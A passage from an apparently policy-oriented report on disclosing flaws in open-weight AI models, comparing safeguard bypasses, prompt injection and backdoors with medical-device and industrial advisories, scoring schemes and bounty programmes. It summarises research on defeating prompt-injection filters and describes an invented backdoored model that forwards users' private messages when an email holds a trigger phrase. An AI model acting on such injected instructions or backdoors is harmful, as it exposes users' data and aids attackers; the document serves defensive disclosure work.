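Fourteen failures among nearly half a million people is very few, but there were no known attacks. The FDA and Abbott advised against replacing the pacemakers as a precaution. They told doctors to discuss the update with patients at the next regular visit, considering each patient's dependence on the pacemaker, its age and the patient's wishes. Patients who could not do without pacing might have the update somewhere with temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker available. Doctors were to record the settings before the update and check them afterwards.

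Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* quotes Stephanie Domas, a medical security engineer, who thought doctors had not really faced this kind of decision before. Abbott would not tell the reporter how many patients had received the update. Cardiovascular Business' *Can implantable CV devices be hacked?* reports that about a quarter of 10,854 patients chose the update in one study, and 3.9% of 155 patients did in a Canadian study. Younger patients, men and people with newer implants were more likely to accept it, perhaps because they expected to have the pacemaker for longer.

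*The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* cites a study, probably the larger of these two, in which 25% of patients received the update at their next visit and no pacing failures followed. This suggests that failures are not common, but the group was too small to rule out rare ones. A quarter of 10,854 is about 2,700 patients. If one update in 33,000 disables a pacemaker, as Abbott's earlier rate implies, a group of that size would most likely have no failures.

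Some patients probably had good reason to decline, such as a battery that would soon need replacing. Protective features can also cause harm. One patient's Abbott defibrillator treated repeated radio connections as a possible attack and switched to a backup mode, which probably led it to shock her unnecessarily.

Under the FDA's guidance, a control should not introduce more risk than the flaw it addresses. Deployers of AI models could use the same rule. A filter on a hospital's chatbot that blocks any mention of overdoses may stop some dangerous answers but also stop a nurse from finding the right dose.

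### What deployers of open-weight models can do

Someone who runs an open-weight model in a product can filter its inputs and outputs, limit what it can do, keep untrusted text separate from instructions, or switch to another model. Researchers have tested all of these measures, and the results vary widely.

Filters are usually smaller models that check text for attacks or harmful content. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters built around a version of Claude. The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written bypass attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed by 23.7%. When Anthropic then invited the public to try to bypass a filtered model, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels of the challenge. Claude is a closed model, but a deployer can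 put the same kind of filter around an open one.

Filters for prompt injection have done worse against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Four of the defences were detectors meant to spot injected instructions. The attacks beat three of these about 90% of the time or more, and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the 12 had looked nearly perfect in their developers' own tests, which mostly used fixed attacks.

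Repeated attempts are a problem for any filter. If a filter stops 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of getting through. A deployer can reduce that chance by blocking accounts after several failures, but this doesn't help against an attacker who plants instructions on a web page, because there is no attacker account to block.

Limiting the model's tools and permissions is closer to Rockwell's switch. The model may still try to follow the attacker's instructions, but it cannot carry them out. Shi and colleagues (2025) built a system called Progent, which checks each action an AI agent attempts against a list of what its task allows. On a standard set of simulated office and banking tasks, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 41.2% to 2.2%. Attackers can still abuse a permission that the task needs. An assistant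 that pays invoices has to be able to make payments, so the deployer might add a spending limit or ask a person to approve each new payee.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule of thumb that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or send information out. Each deployer can choose which of the three to give up, much as Animas insulin pump users could choose between the remote and the pump's buttons.

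A simple way to separate untrusted text from instructions is to mark it so that the model can tell them apart. Nasr and colleagues defeated two defences of this general kind at least 95% of the time. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) tests a stricter method called CaMeL. One model plans the task from the user's request alone, while a second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of data came from and what the agent may do with it. CaMeL completed 77% of the test tasks with security guarantees, compared with 84% for an unprotected system.

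That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a company whose agent handles money, but the deployer also has to write sensible rules about where data may go. Even with CaMeL, a hostile document can still make its summary misleading, though it can't make the agent send money.

Switching to another model can help if the deployer tests the new one first. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. DeepSeek and the American developers have since released newer models, so the ratio is out of date, but differences that large are worth checking for. A newer or larger model is not necessarily safer. Zou and colleagues (2025) ran a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 agents. More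 than 60,000 succeeded, and a model's resistance had little to do with its size or general ability.

These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the measures. But a deployer who can take only one measure should probably restrict the model's permissions, because this limits the damage from attacks that the filter misses and from flaws that nobody has found yet. It also has little downside if the model never needed the access.

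### Defences outside the model

All of these measures depend on the user choosing to apply them, as the FDA's compensating controls do. Someone misusing a private copy of a model won't apply them, so a notice to users does not prevent that misuse.

An attacker needs more than the model's answer. Someone who wants to make a dangerous virus has to obtain genetic material, and someone who wants to break into a hospital needs the hospital to have a weakness. Defenders can remove conditions like these without changing the model, which makes them the place to look for protective measures when a safeguard bypass affects private copies.

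Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from companies, many of which check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. In *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues showed that AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software missed some of the sequences. They worked with the software's makers on an update, after which the software caught an average of 97% of the redesigned sequences most likely to still work.

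They warned the screening companies and government officials first, and published only after the update was in use. They gave the sensitive data to a biosecurity organisation, which decides who may see it. The screening companies could update their software even though nobody could have recalled the AI design tools, several of which were open.

Screening DNA orders only works if the seller does it well. In a 2023 test with the FBI's knowledge, MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 of them sent the material. Laboratories can also make short pieces of DNA on their own machines. Screening is therefore an obstacle mainly for people with little skill or equipment, who are also the people a bypassed model would help most.

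Faster patching gives similar protection against cyberattacks. If a bypassed model helps somebody exploit a known flaw, the attack fails against organisations that have installed the patch, but many haven't. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of flaws in equipment at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and took a median of 32 days. No organisation will patch everything as fast as AI can now turn a patch into an exploit, but cutting the delay from a month to a few days would help against every attacker, whichever model they used.

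Factories that cannot patch quickly can still separate their networks and use Rockwell's switch. A controller that nobody can reach from the internet is much harder to attack, with or without an AI model's help.

These defences work only if an attacker has to pass through a point that somebody else controls, such as a DNA order that the supplier can refuse or unpatched software that its owner can update. An attacker who persuades a lonely person to join a terrorist group, or imitates a relative's voice on the telephone, does not pass through such a point, except perhaps where a bank can delay the payment. Better outside defences may reduce these harms only a little, so the argument for withholding the bypass method is stronger.

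Who should hear about a bypass depends partly on who can act on the warning. If testers find that a bypassed model gives unusually good help with designing toxins, DNA screening companies can do more with a private warning than most deployers can. The companies need to know which kinds of sequence the model can help with, but not how to bypass its safeguards.

### Whether the notice gives the flaw away

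Attackers can learn something from every protective measure. Advice to lock the cabinet suggests that an attack requires physical access, and advice to unplug a monitor suggests that the attack comes over the network. Rockwell went further and told readers that its software contained a key somebody could discover. That was probably acceptable, since three groups had already found the problem and owners needed to understand why a password would not help.

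For AI models, a protective measure that covers many attacks usually reveals less to attackers than one aimed at a single attack. For example, stopping a model from sending email after it has read an outside document protects against most prompt injections that steal data by email, and reveals almost nothing new. A published filter that recognises one attack reveals much more, because an attacker can study what it blocks and run a copy privately, changing the attack until it passes.

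We can compare the two using the formula from the earlier worked example. Suppose again that a fifth of capable attackers can already use a prompt injection flaw and that the benefit from better choices and better models is 0.05. The other numbers are guesses, as before.

| What the finder publishes | Share of attackers who can then use the flaw | Share of harm prevented | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
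| Nothing | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| General advice to limit permissions | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| A filter for this attack | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| The same filter, if every attacker can work out the attack from it | 1 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

The filter prevents more of the harm than the general advice, but it is slightly worse overall because more attackers can learn the attack from it. If AI tools let every attacker reconstruct the attack from the filter, publishing it does more harm than silence. Publishing the general advice would still be better than silence unless it let more than about 42% of attackers use the flaw.

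People ignore general advice. Deployers have heard many times that they should limit permissions, just as factory owners have heard that they should keep controllers off the internet. A notice about a specific model, with a measured success rate and an example of what an attacker could do to a user, gives deployers a better reason to act. A finder can publish these details without including the attack.

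A finder who has a filter that blocks a safeguard bypass should send it privately to the companies that host the model. The hosts should run the filter on their own servers, since putting it in the model's public download would give it to everyone with a private copy. Attackers can still test a host's filter by sending requests, but the host can see those requests.

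## Advisories, identifiers and severity scores

When a finder publishes a warning, people need to be able to check whether it applies to the systems they run. CISA has a standard format for such warnings about control systems, and parts of it would also work for AI models.

### A notice without a fix

On 2 December 2025, CISA published *Iskra iHUB and iHUB Lite*, an advisory about two gateways that collect data from smart meters. Anyone who can reach one of these gateways over a network can open its management page without logging in. The advisory has all the usual fields, although there was no fix to announce because the Slovenian maker, Iskra, had not answered CISA's messages.

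CISA lists every version as affected. Owners don't need to check which version they have, but they have no safe version to move to.

CISA classifies the weakness as CWE-306, "Missing Authentication for Critical Function", in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of the kinds of design and programming mistakes. The CVE identifier, CVE-2025-13510, refers to this specific flaw in this product. The record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, shows that CISA's control-systems team handled the entry, so Iskra's silence did not stop the flaw from getting an identifier.

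The severity score is 9.1 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and 9.3 under version 4. An analyst calculates the score by answering a fixed set of questions. CISA judged that an attacker could work over a network, under ordinary conditions, without an account or help from a user. It also judged that the attacker could seriously compromise the device's confidentiality and integrity but not affect its availability.

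CVSS gives each answer a number. In version 3.1, the answers about ease of attack give 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887. The answers about damage give 6.42 × (1 - 0.44 × 0.44 × 1) = 5.177. The total is 9.064, which CVSS rounds up to 9.1. The score does not depend on how many gateways there are or whether anyone is attacking them.

Version 4 also scores damage to systems beyond the vulnerable one. CISA rated this "none", which is hard to reconcile with its warning in the same advisory that an attacker could manipulate connected systems.

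The background fields give the sector (energy), where people use the product (worldwide) and where the company has its headquarters. CISA also credits the researcher, Souvik Kandar.

Under mitigations, CISA reports that Iskra did not respond and refers readers to the company's contact page. It also gives its standard advice to keep equipment off the internet, put it behind firewalls and use a secure connection for remote access. CISA says its control-system advisories focus mainly on mitigations that vendors have published. If a vendor has published none, the mitigations field, which is the most important one, contains only advice that would suit almost any controller. A maker can provide more specific measures even for a product it no longer supports, as Schneider does in CISA's *Schneider Electric ConneXium Network Manager*.

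The last two fields are known exploitation and update history. CISA had heard of no exploitation, and the update history has a single entry. An update history can be misleading if nobody maintains it. CISA's *Siemens RUGGEDCOM ROX II* (2025) explains that since January 2023 the agency has not updated its advisories on Siemens products after first publishing them. An owner who checks only CISA's copy could miss a later fix.

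### Versions for machines and for patients

CISA also publishes each advisory in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a format that software can read, so a company with thousands of devices can automatically compare the advisory with its inventory. CISA's *Transforming Vulnerability Management* announced CSAF files for every new control-system advisory and for older ones back to 2017.

The Iskra file, CISA's *ICSA-25-336-02* (2025), handles the affected versions well, with a short code that means "all versions", but it handles the missing fix badly. The only entry under remediations is labelled "mitigation", yet it contains only a note that Iskra did not respond. An automatic tool could therefore report that a mitigation exists when the entry contains none. CSAF's label for flaws with no available remedy would have been more accurate. CISA's actual advice is in the general notes,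 where a program looking for remedies might not find it.

FDA safety communications are for people making medical decisions. They usually give separate recommendations for patients and caregivers and for healthcare providers, and explain how to report a problem. For the Abbott pacemakers, CISA wrote for technical staff and included a CVSS score, which would be of little use to a patient deciding whether to have the update. The FDA told doctors and patients how long the update took, what could go wrong and when to discuss it.

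AI models need both sorts of notice. A company can search its inventory for an affected model, but someone using its app may not know which model the app runs. The company would have to write the plain-language notice, since the finder and the model's developer don't know who its customers are.

### How good the advisories are

Dragos, a security company for industrial equipment, reviews each year's advisories. Its *Launched* (2026) reports that 25% of the advisories in 2025 had neither a patch nor a mitigation, and that Dragos had to provide alternative mitigations for 52%. Even if the 52% includes all of the 25%, at least 27% of advisories offered a remedy that Dragos thought needed an alternative.

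In a press release, Dragos gives the first figure as 26% and says that 25% of the vulnerabilities listed by CISA's control-systems team and the US National Vulnerability Database had incorrect CVSS scores. Dragos sells the kind of guidance it finds missing, so it has an interest in the result. Its figures are still plausible, given the Iskra advisory.

Errors in scores matter because owners often use the scores to decide what to fix first. Dragos thought only 3% of the year's vulnerabilities needed immediate action. Another 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for compensating controls, and 27% were not worth fixing. Attackers were exploiting 4%. In several incidents Dragos told the vendor about an attack in progress, then waited more than 90 days for a public notice while attacks continued elsewhere. Such delays are harmful because the median time from disclosure to a public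 exploit was 24 days, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*.

An advisory can still be useful when a product has no maker left to contact. ScadaBR is a free, open-source program for monitoring industrial equipment, and its last release was in September 2021. Dream Research Labs' *Vulnerability Advisory* (2026) describes four flaws that together let an outsider run commands on the system without logging in. The researchers reported the flaws to CISA on 10 March 2026, and CISA published its advisory 70 days later. No patch existed, and ScadaBR had no maintainers to write one. The researchers advised users to isolate the program at once, to assume that attackers had broken in if it had ever been exposed to the internet, and to plan a move to software with active maintainers.

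Advice to migrate is probably also the most useful thing that an advisory can offer the deployers of an abandoned open-weight model.

### Whether a model can have a CVE identifier

Many companies' security tools look for vulnerable products by CVE identifier, so they may miss a flaw that doesn't have one. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that individual models should rarely get CVE identifiers.

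NVIDIA divides the flaws that people propose for model CVEs into three groups. The first is bugs in the software that loads or serves a model, which NVIDIA attributes to that software. The second is tampered weights and poisoned data, which it treats as supply-chain problems that companies can better address by checking where files came from. The third is statistical behaviours, such as memorising training data or being susceptible to bypasses. NVIDIA doesn't consider these vulnerabilities, because the model is applying its parameters as trained. It compares the model to a database that an attacker queries through a badly written website, where the fault is in the website because the database works as designed.

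NVIDIA also asks whether an identifier would help users find and fix something specific to one model. An entry noting that a language model is open to bypasses would only repeat what is true of all language models. NVIDIA allows one narrow exception, for weights deliberately poisoned to create a reproducible backdoor.

This argument is convincing for weaknesses that all models share to about the same degree, but models often differ a great deal. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, reliably bypassing the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while the safeguards of two other models held. These are closed models, but open ones probably vary too, and a deployer choosing between them would want to look up how easily each can be bypassed. NVIDIA's position also relies on the surrounding application to catch hostile requests, but someone misusing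 a private copy controls the application too.

Spring, Galyardt and colleagues at CERT/CC had already asked, in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), what would change if machine-learning flaws did receive CVE identifiers. They used a broader definition, under which a vulnerability is any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one. Design decisions can cause vulnerabilities in this sense, so a flaw can count as one even if the system is working as designed.

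Spring and colleagues distinguished between a learning algorithm and a model object, the trained file it produces. CVE identifiers apply to flaws in products and protocols, but not to general categories of weakness, configuration errors or a single installation. A published model file is much like a product. An algorithm is harder to classify because it resembles a protocol that many companies implement, but its flaws can be as general as a category of weakness.

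CERT/CC tried the general approach in March 2020, when it assigned VU#425163, a number from its own series, to its notice about classifiers trained by gradient descent. It knew of no practical solution and could suggest only partial defences. The note was accurate, but it applied to so many products that it gave users no reason to replace one with another, which is roughly the outcome NVIDIA worries about.

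There are a few narrower precedents. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, identified two CVE entries for machine-learning systems. One concerned a Proofpoint email filter that revealed enough about its scoring for an attacker to copy the model. The remedy was to reveal less, which supports NVIDIA's view that the fault lies in the surrounding product. In another case, closer to a safeguard bypass, researchers found a way to get malware past Cylance's AI-based detector. CERT/CC published a note, but the flaw never received a CVE identifier.

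A similar dispute arose in control systems over controllers that accept any command. Their designers had intended this, so the problem often got no CVE identifier. In 2022 Forescout obtained identifiers for such designs in OT:ICEFALL, its study of 56 flaws. Forescout argued that owners need to know how a device is insecure, not just that it is, before they can manage the risk. About three quarters of the affected product families had some form of security certification, so owners could easily have thought the products were safe.

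OT:ICEFALL shows that an intended behaviour can have an identifier if someone describes it precisely. Forescout named particular devices and functions. An entry for an AI model should be equally specific, for instance by naming the backdoored file or the version that is unusually vulnerable to prompt injection.

Who assigns the identifiers also matters. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that Lindsey Cerkovnik, a CISA official, wants AI companies better represented in the programme. By the end of March 2026, 502 organisations could assign identifiers. The discussion was mainly about flaws that AI finds in other software, but a developer that joined these organisations could also get the first say on whether flaws in its own models qualify for identifiers. Cattell and colleagues note that MITRE, the non-profit that manages the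 catalogue, handles disputes, so a finder could appeal the developer's decision.

A bypass without a CVE identifier still needs a public number, so that a customer can ask a supplier whether it has dealt with that particular bypass.

### Which copies have the flaw

A deployer also has to work out whether it is running the affected model. OASIS, the standards body behind CSAF, recommends listing each affected version, because software can easily check for an exact match. CSAF also lets publishers identify a product in eight other ways, such as by serial number, file hash or a link to a list of its components.

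A hash can identify a model file even if it has been renamed, and OASIS tells users to trust the hash when it matches but the file name doesn't. But the hash changes completely if someone changes a single number in the weights, compresses the model, trains it further or converts it to another file format. A match therefore proves that a deployer has the affected file, but a deployer without a match could still have a modified copy with the same vulnerability.

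A draft of CSAF 2.1, which OASIS (2026) released for public review, is stricter about what these identifiers may cover. It requires an identifier to match the named product in its entirety. The hash of a base model could not stand for the models derived from it, so each of those would need its own entry. The publisher can't easily list them as a version range either, because people name derived models as they like and the names don't follow any order.

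Lineage records can trace some of the copies that hashes miss. On Hugging Face, people who upload a derived model can name the model they started from, so anyone can follow the chain. But uploaders may leave the field blank or fill it in wrongly, and private models never appear there. Lineage records also don't show whether a derived model has a particular flaw, since derived models inherit only some flaws. Ordinary software has this problem too. ScadaBR is a modified version of an older program, Mango M2M, but the published notice covers only ScadaBR 1.2.0, so anyone running another program derived from Mango would have to test it themselves.

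A software bill of materials lists the components of a finished product. A hospital could use it to find out that its dictation software contains an affected model under another brand name, but only if the supplier named the model instead of writing something like "fine-tuned language model". If the supplier trained its own model on another model's answers, there may be no copied component to list, even though the new model could have picked up a flaw from the other one.

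An AI advisory should list the exact files that the finder tested and the results for any derived models, and state that other copies may be affected. The finder could also give a coordinator a private test for the flaw. Deployers could then have doubtful copies checked without learning the trigger or the method.

### A rate instead of a yes or no

The Iskra gateway does not require a password, so one test is enough to show that a device is vulnerable. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a refusal on one attempt and a full answer on the next. The prompt may also work for some harmful requests but not others.

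Cattell and colleagues argue that reports of flaws in machine learning systems need to meet a statistical standard. Everyone expects a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report about one missed email is of little use to the filter's maker. A report becomes valuable when it describes an easy way to get past the filter repeatedly. They add that some failures are unacceptable even once, so no single threshold would suit every flaw.

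An advisory should give the number of attempts and successes, the model's settings and how the testers judged success. Small tests can be very misleading. If a bypass fails 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, so 20 failures are weak evidence for declaring a new version "not affected". After 300 failures in a row, the upper limit is about 1%.

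The method of judging matters at least as much. In Chang and colleagues' experiment on related models, the success rate according to the automatic judge was nearly twice what an audit suggested. Testers also need to report whether they based success on a single attempt at each request or on the best of twenty, because an attacker can keep trying.

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures the cost of a reliable bypass. This measure accounts for repeated attempts and is easier for a non-specialist to understand, but it depends on the testers' skill and on current prices, so an advisory that gives a cost should also give the date.

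### Scoring severity

CVSS can score many flaws that harm deployers, but it can't sensibly score a safeguard bypass, because it measures damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. A model that helps someone plan a poisoning exposes no private data and keeps running normally.

If an analyst answers "none" to all three questions about damage, the CVSS score is 0, however easy the bypass is. If the analyst instead treats the failed refusal as a slight loss of integrity, and the attack is as easy as the one on the Iskra flaw, version 3.1 gives 6.42 × 0.22 + 3.887 = 5.299, which rounds to 5.3. The score would be the same whether the model explained how to pick a lock or how to make a nerve agent.

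Medical device makers had a milder version of this problem. CVSS gives a serious loss of integrity the same value whether it affects a billing record or the settings of an insulin pump. MITRE therefore wrote a rubric for applying CVSS to medical devices, which the FDA qualified in 2020 as a tool for manufacturers. It keeps the CVSS formula but adds questions to help scorers choose each value, such as whether the flaw could affect a patient's treatment. A similar rubric for AI could include a question about whether the deployer lets the model send messages or spend money. It would make scores for prompt injection and backdoors more consistent, but it wouldn't help with bypasses, because the formula would still not account for harm to outsiders.

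In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for bypasses that help with cyberattacks. It followed the June export controls, which CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) traces to reports that researchers at Amazon and elsewhere had bypassed Claude Fable 5. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An analyst adds up scores on four axes:

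- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the bypass into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the method.

If the capability gain is zero, the level is CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which analysts can raise but not lower.

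Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in widely used software. A bypass that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same bypass would score CJS-0 today, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

This scale is much better than CVSS for bypasses, but it produces odd results for open-weight models. If somebody has already posted a version of a model modified to never refuse, a new bypass for the original adds no capability and would arguably score CJS-0. That may be a fair rating of the bypass, but readers could easily mistake it for a rating of the model.

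Another rule lets analysts raise the level of a bypass that has no near-term mitigation. Practically every bypass in downloaded weights meets that condition, so raising them all would do little to show which are worse.

Discoverability also changes with publication. A method scores 0 on this axis while a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum once it is public. A careless advisory could therefore raise the severity of the flaw it describes. The update history should record each score change and the reason for it.

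Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) criticises the scale for ignoring how a model is deployed. The same bypass is much more serious in a model that controls a company's servers than in one that answers customers' questions. The article also notes that CISA has stopped using CVSS scores to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. CISA now uses a decision method called SSVC, which also considers factors such as whether attackers are already exploiting a flaw. Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body, such as the software security non-profit OWASP, to run the scale, because one that belongs to AI companies may lack credibility. OWASP is already developing a broader scoring system that covers poisoned data as well as bypasses.

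0DIN, an AI bug bounty programme that Mozilla started, rates a bypass as more severe if it works on more models from more companies (*Jailbreak Evaluation*), a factor that Anthropic's four axes leave out. This suits open weights, since bypasses often carry over to other models. But 0DIN's overall score also depends on how much prohibited content a model produces (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). Such content might be no more useful to an attacker than a library book, so the score can't replace Anthropic's question about capability gain.

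An advisory should include the answers used to calculate its severity score, whichever scale the finder uses. A hosting company might care most about breadth and a government about capability gain, and neither can work these out from a single number.

### A sample advisory

Suppose an invented company, Fellside AI, has published an open-weight model, Tarn-30B, and a finder discovers a backdoor in version 1.1. If an email contains a certain phrase, the model tries to forward its user's private messages to an outside address. The middle column of the table is an advisory for this backdoor. The right-hand column uses the same fields for a bypass that makes the model help with cyberattacks. All the test results are invented.

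| Field | Backdoor | Safeguard bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE number | Number from another database |
| Affected files | Version 1.1, with a hash for each file | Versions 1.0 and 1.1, with a hash for each file |
| Derived models | Compressed copy affected; treat fine-tuned copies as affected; distilled models unknown | Compressed copy affected; also works on one model from another company |
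| Weakness | Embedded Malicious Code (CWE-506) | No close match |
| Success rate | 372 of 400 attempts with the phrase, 0 of 400 without it | 310 of 400 harmful requests, one attempt each |
| Severity | CVSS 7.5 if the model can read and send email, 5.3 if it can only write summaries | CVSS empty; Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, with the score on each axis |
| Fixed version | 1.2 (0 of 400 attempts with the phrase) | Empty |
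| Measures for users | Stop the model from sending email, then move to 1.2 | Empty for private copies; hosts can request a filter |
| Known exploitation | None in the logs of three large hosts | Unknown |
| Details withheld | The phrase, which hosts can request | The method |
| Update history | Day 1: first published. Day 9: compressed copy added | Day 1: first published |

The backdoor advisory is nearly complete. It has two severity scores because the damage depends on what the deployer lets the model do. The fixed version comes with a test result that can't rule out a true backdoor success rate of up to about 0.7%. The test also covers only the one phrase the finder knows about, so deployers should restrict the new version's permissions too if they can.

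NVIDIA's exception covers only deliberate backdoors, so a dispute like the one over the Contec monitor could delay the CVE number. The advisory shouldn't have to wait for that number.

The bypass advisory has gaps in the fields people normally read first. Listing a more resistant version as a fix would mislead readers, since attackers can keep version 1.1. Writing "None known" under known exploitation would also mislead them. Leaving these fields visibly empty is better than filling them with general advice, as CISA did for Iskra.

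A bypass advisory also needs to list measures that potential victims can take, and CISA's format has no field for them. If the bypassed model is particularly good at attacking one kind of software, the field could name that software, so its owners know what to patch first.

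## Who receives reports and who must be told

In the invented backdoor advisory, three large hosts had checked their logs, so somebody must have told them about the backdoor before publication. A real finder might not know whom to tell. In ordinary software, a report goes to the maker. If the maker doesn't answer, or if several makers share the flaw, a coordinator can step in, which is a neutral body that passes reports between finders, makers and users. With an open-weight model, the maker may be able to do less about a report than almost any other recipient.

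### What a coordinator adds

A maker knows its own products but has little reason to look for the same flaw in a competitor's. CERT/CC's *Multiple vendors vulnerable to Unicode Normalization Collision on macOS (APFS)* (16 November 2026) covers several programs that compare file names differently from Apple's file system. An attacker who writes "ss" instead of "ß" can get them to overwrite a protected file. One notice covers all the affected makers, several of which have issued patches.

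A coordinator can also give a second opinion when a finder and a maker disagree about whether a flaw is real or how serious it is. It usually can't force the maker to fix anything, but it can publish over the maker's objection, as CISA's 45-day rule allows. A finder could publish alone, but would face more legal risk, and people would be less likely to believe the warning.

CISA, which coordinates reports about ordinary IT as well as industrial and medical equipment, also sponsors CERT/CC. Both used to take reports through VINCE, a platform CERT/CC built in 2020. *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CISA switched to a successor, VINCE-NT, on 17 September. CISA manages the new platform itself and says it better supports cases involving several makers and automates parts of publishing an advisory. Active cases are moving to VINCE-NT,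 while inactive ones stay on VINCE.

According to CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, all reports to CISA have had to go through VINCE-NT since 17 November, while reports sent through the old VINCE still go to CERT/CC. A finder who uses an old link could therefore wait for CISA to act on a report it never received.

Health care also has membership bodies for sharing warnings, such as Health-ISAC, where hospitals, drug companies and device makers exchange information about threats, some of it before publication. Membership lets a manufacturer reach many hospitals' security staff at once, and the FDA's enforcement policy gives manufacturers a reason to join. Deployers of open-weight models work in every industry, so no single body is likely to include most of them.

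### How AI developers receive reports

Many AI companies have no public way to receive a report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found no disclosure channel at 36% of 264 AI vendors, though only 8% of companies that develop models lacked one. A channel for ordinary security flaws may not accept reports of safeguard bypasses. Of the 11 vendors whose policies mentioned bypasses, three accepted reports of them.

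Google said it excluded bypasses from its security programme because a bypass affects only the user's own session and because preventing bypasses completely may be infeasible. The first reason makes sense if the programme exists to protect Google's users from each other, but it leaves out harm to third parties. The second is true, but a company can still block a particular bypass on its own service.

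OpenAI's policy excluded some model problems because they "cannot be fixed directly". The same reasoning would exclude nearly every flaw in open-weight models.

Google prefers people to report bypasses through its products because it thinks fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this reasoning, since some methods can block a whole class of bypasses from a few examples. They also tried the two reporting tools, a thumbs-down button that gave no acknowledgement and a legal form that did not promise any action. Neither had anywhere to describe how a bypass worked.

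Having an address for reports doesn't guarantee a reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal bypass and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step help with a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic response. This year the security firm Adversa AI told xAI about a flaw that let attackers steal users' prompts. *Policy Pulse* reports that xAI acknowledged the report in June but had not answered two further messages when Adversa published the flaw, eleven weeks after first reporting it.

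Adversa said the flaw it found should be fixed in the software around the model. A company that sends every report about AI to its model-safety team might send this one to people who can't fix it. With open weights, the surrounding software often comes from another organisation, so a finder should check where the flaw is before choosing whom to tell.

### Confidentiality and self-graded severity

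Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting bypasses. Both run bounty programmes for bypasses that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and submit the bypass for the company to grade against criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid disclosure without its consent, even after the company has resolved the problem.

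There is a good reason for such terms to keep a working method private until the company has blocked it, but that reason doesn't explain why they also bar researchers from saying, after a fix, that a bypass existed. It is also unclear whether these agreements let a researcher warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

Someone who finds a bypass in an open-weight model and then discovers that it also works on a closed model should read the bounty terms before submitting it, because they might lose the right to warn the companies that host the open model if they claim the reward.

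Anthropic's newer programme for reporting bypasses of Claude Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without an NDA, publish at a time coordinated with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the June shutdown of Fable 5, rather than to the severity of the risk. They may be right, although the case for secrecy is also stronger for biological weapons than for most cyberattacks.

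In its joint guide of July 2026, CISA advises software makers against blanket restrictions such as NDAs. It also tells them to check that any outside bounty platform they use doesn't impose such restrictions.

Companies that grade the reports they receive have an incentive to understate their severity, because admitting to a universal bypass is embarrassing. They may also worry that a written record of a danger would help someone who later sues them for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that companies publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. Senior managers could overrule the expert, but the company would have to include each overruling in public statistics. Shared severity scales would let outsiders check the grades.

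They would also limit NDAs to the prompts and the harmful answers. Researchers could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected developers sooner. In the longer term they want a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would grade reports, notify every affected developer under one short embargo, and pay rewards from a fund that the developers finance.

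The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, brokered an information-sharing agreement among members that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much members use the agreement. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether a bypass reported to one member reaches the others. The agreement does little for most open-weight models, because the main Chinese developers are not members.

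### Legal protection for researchers

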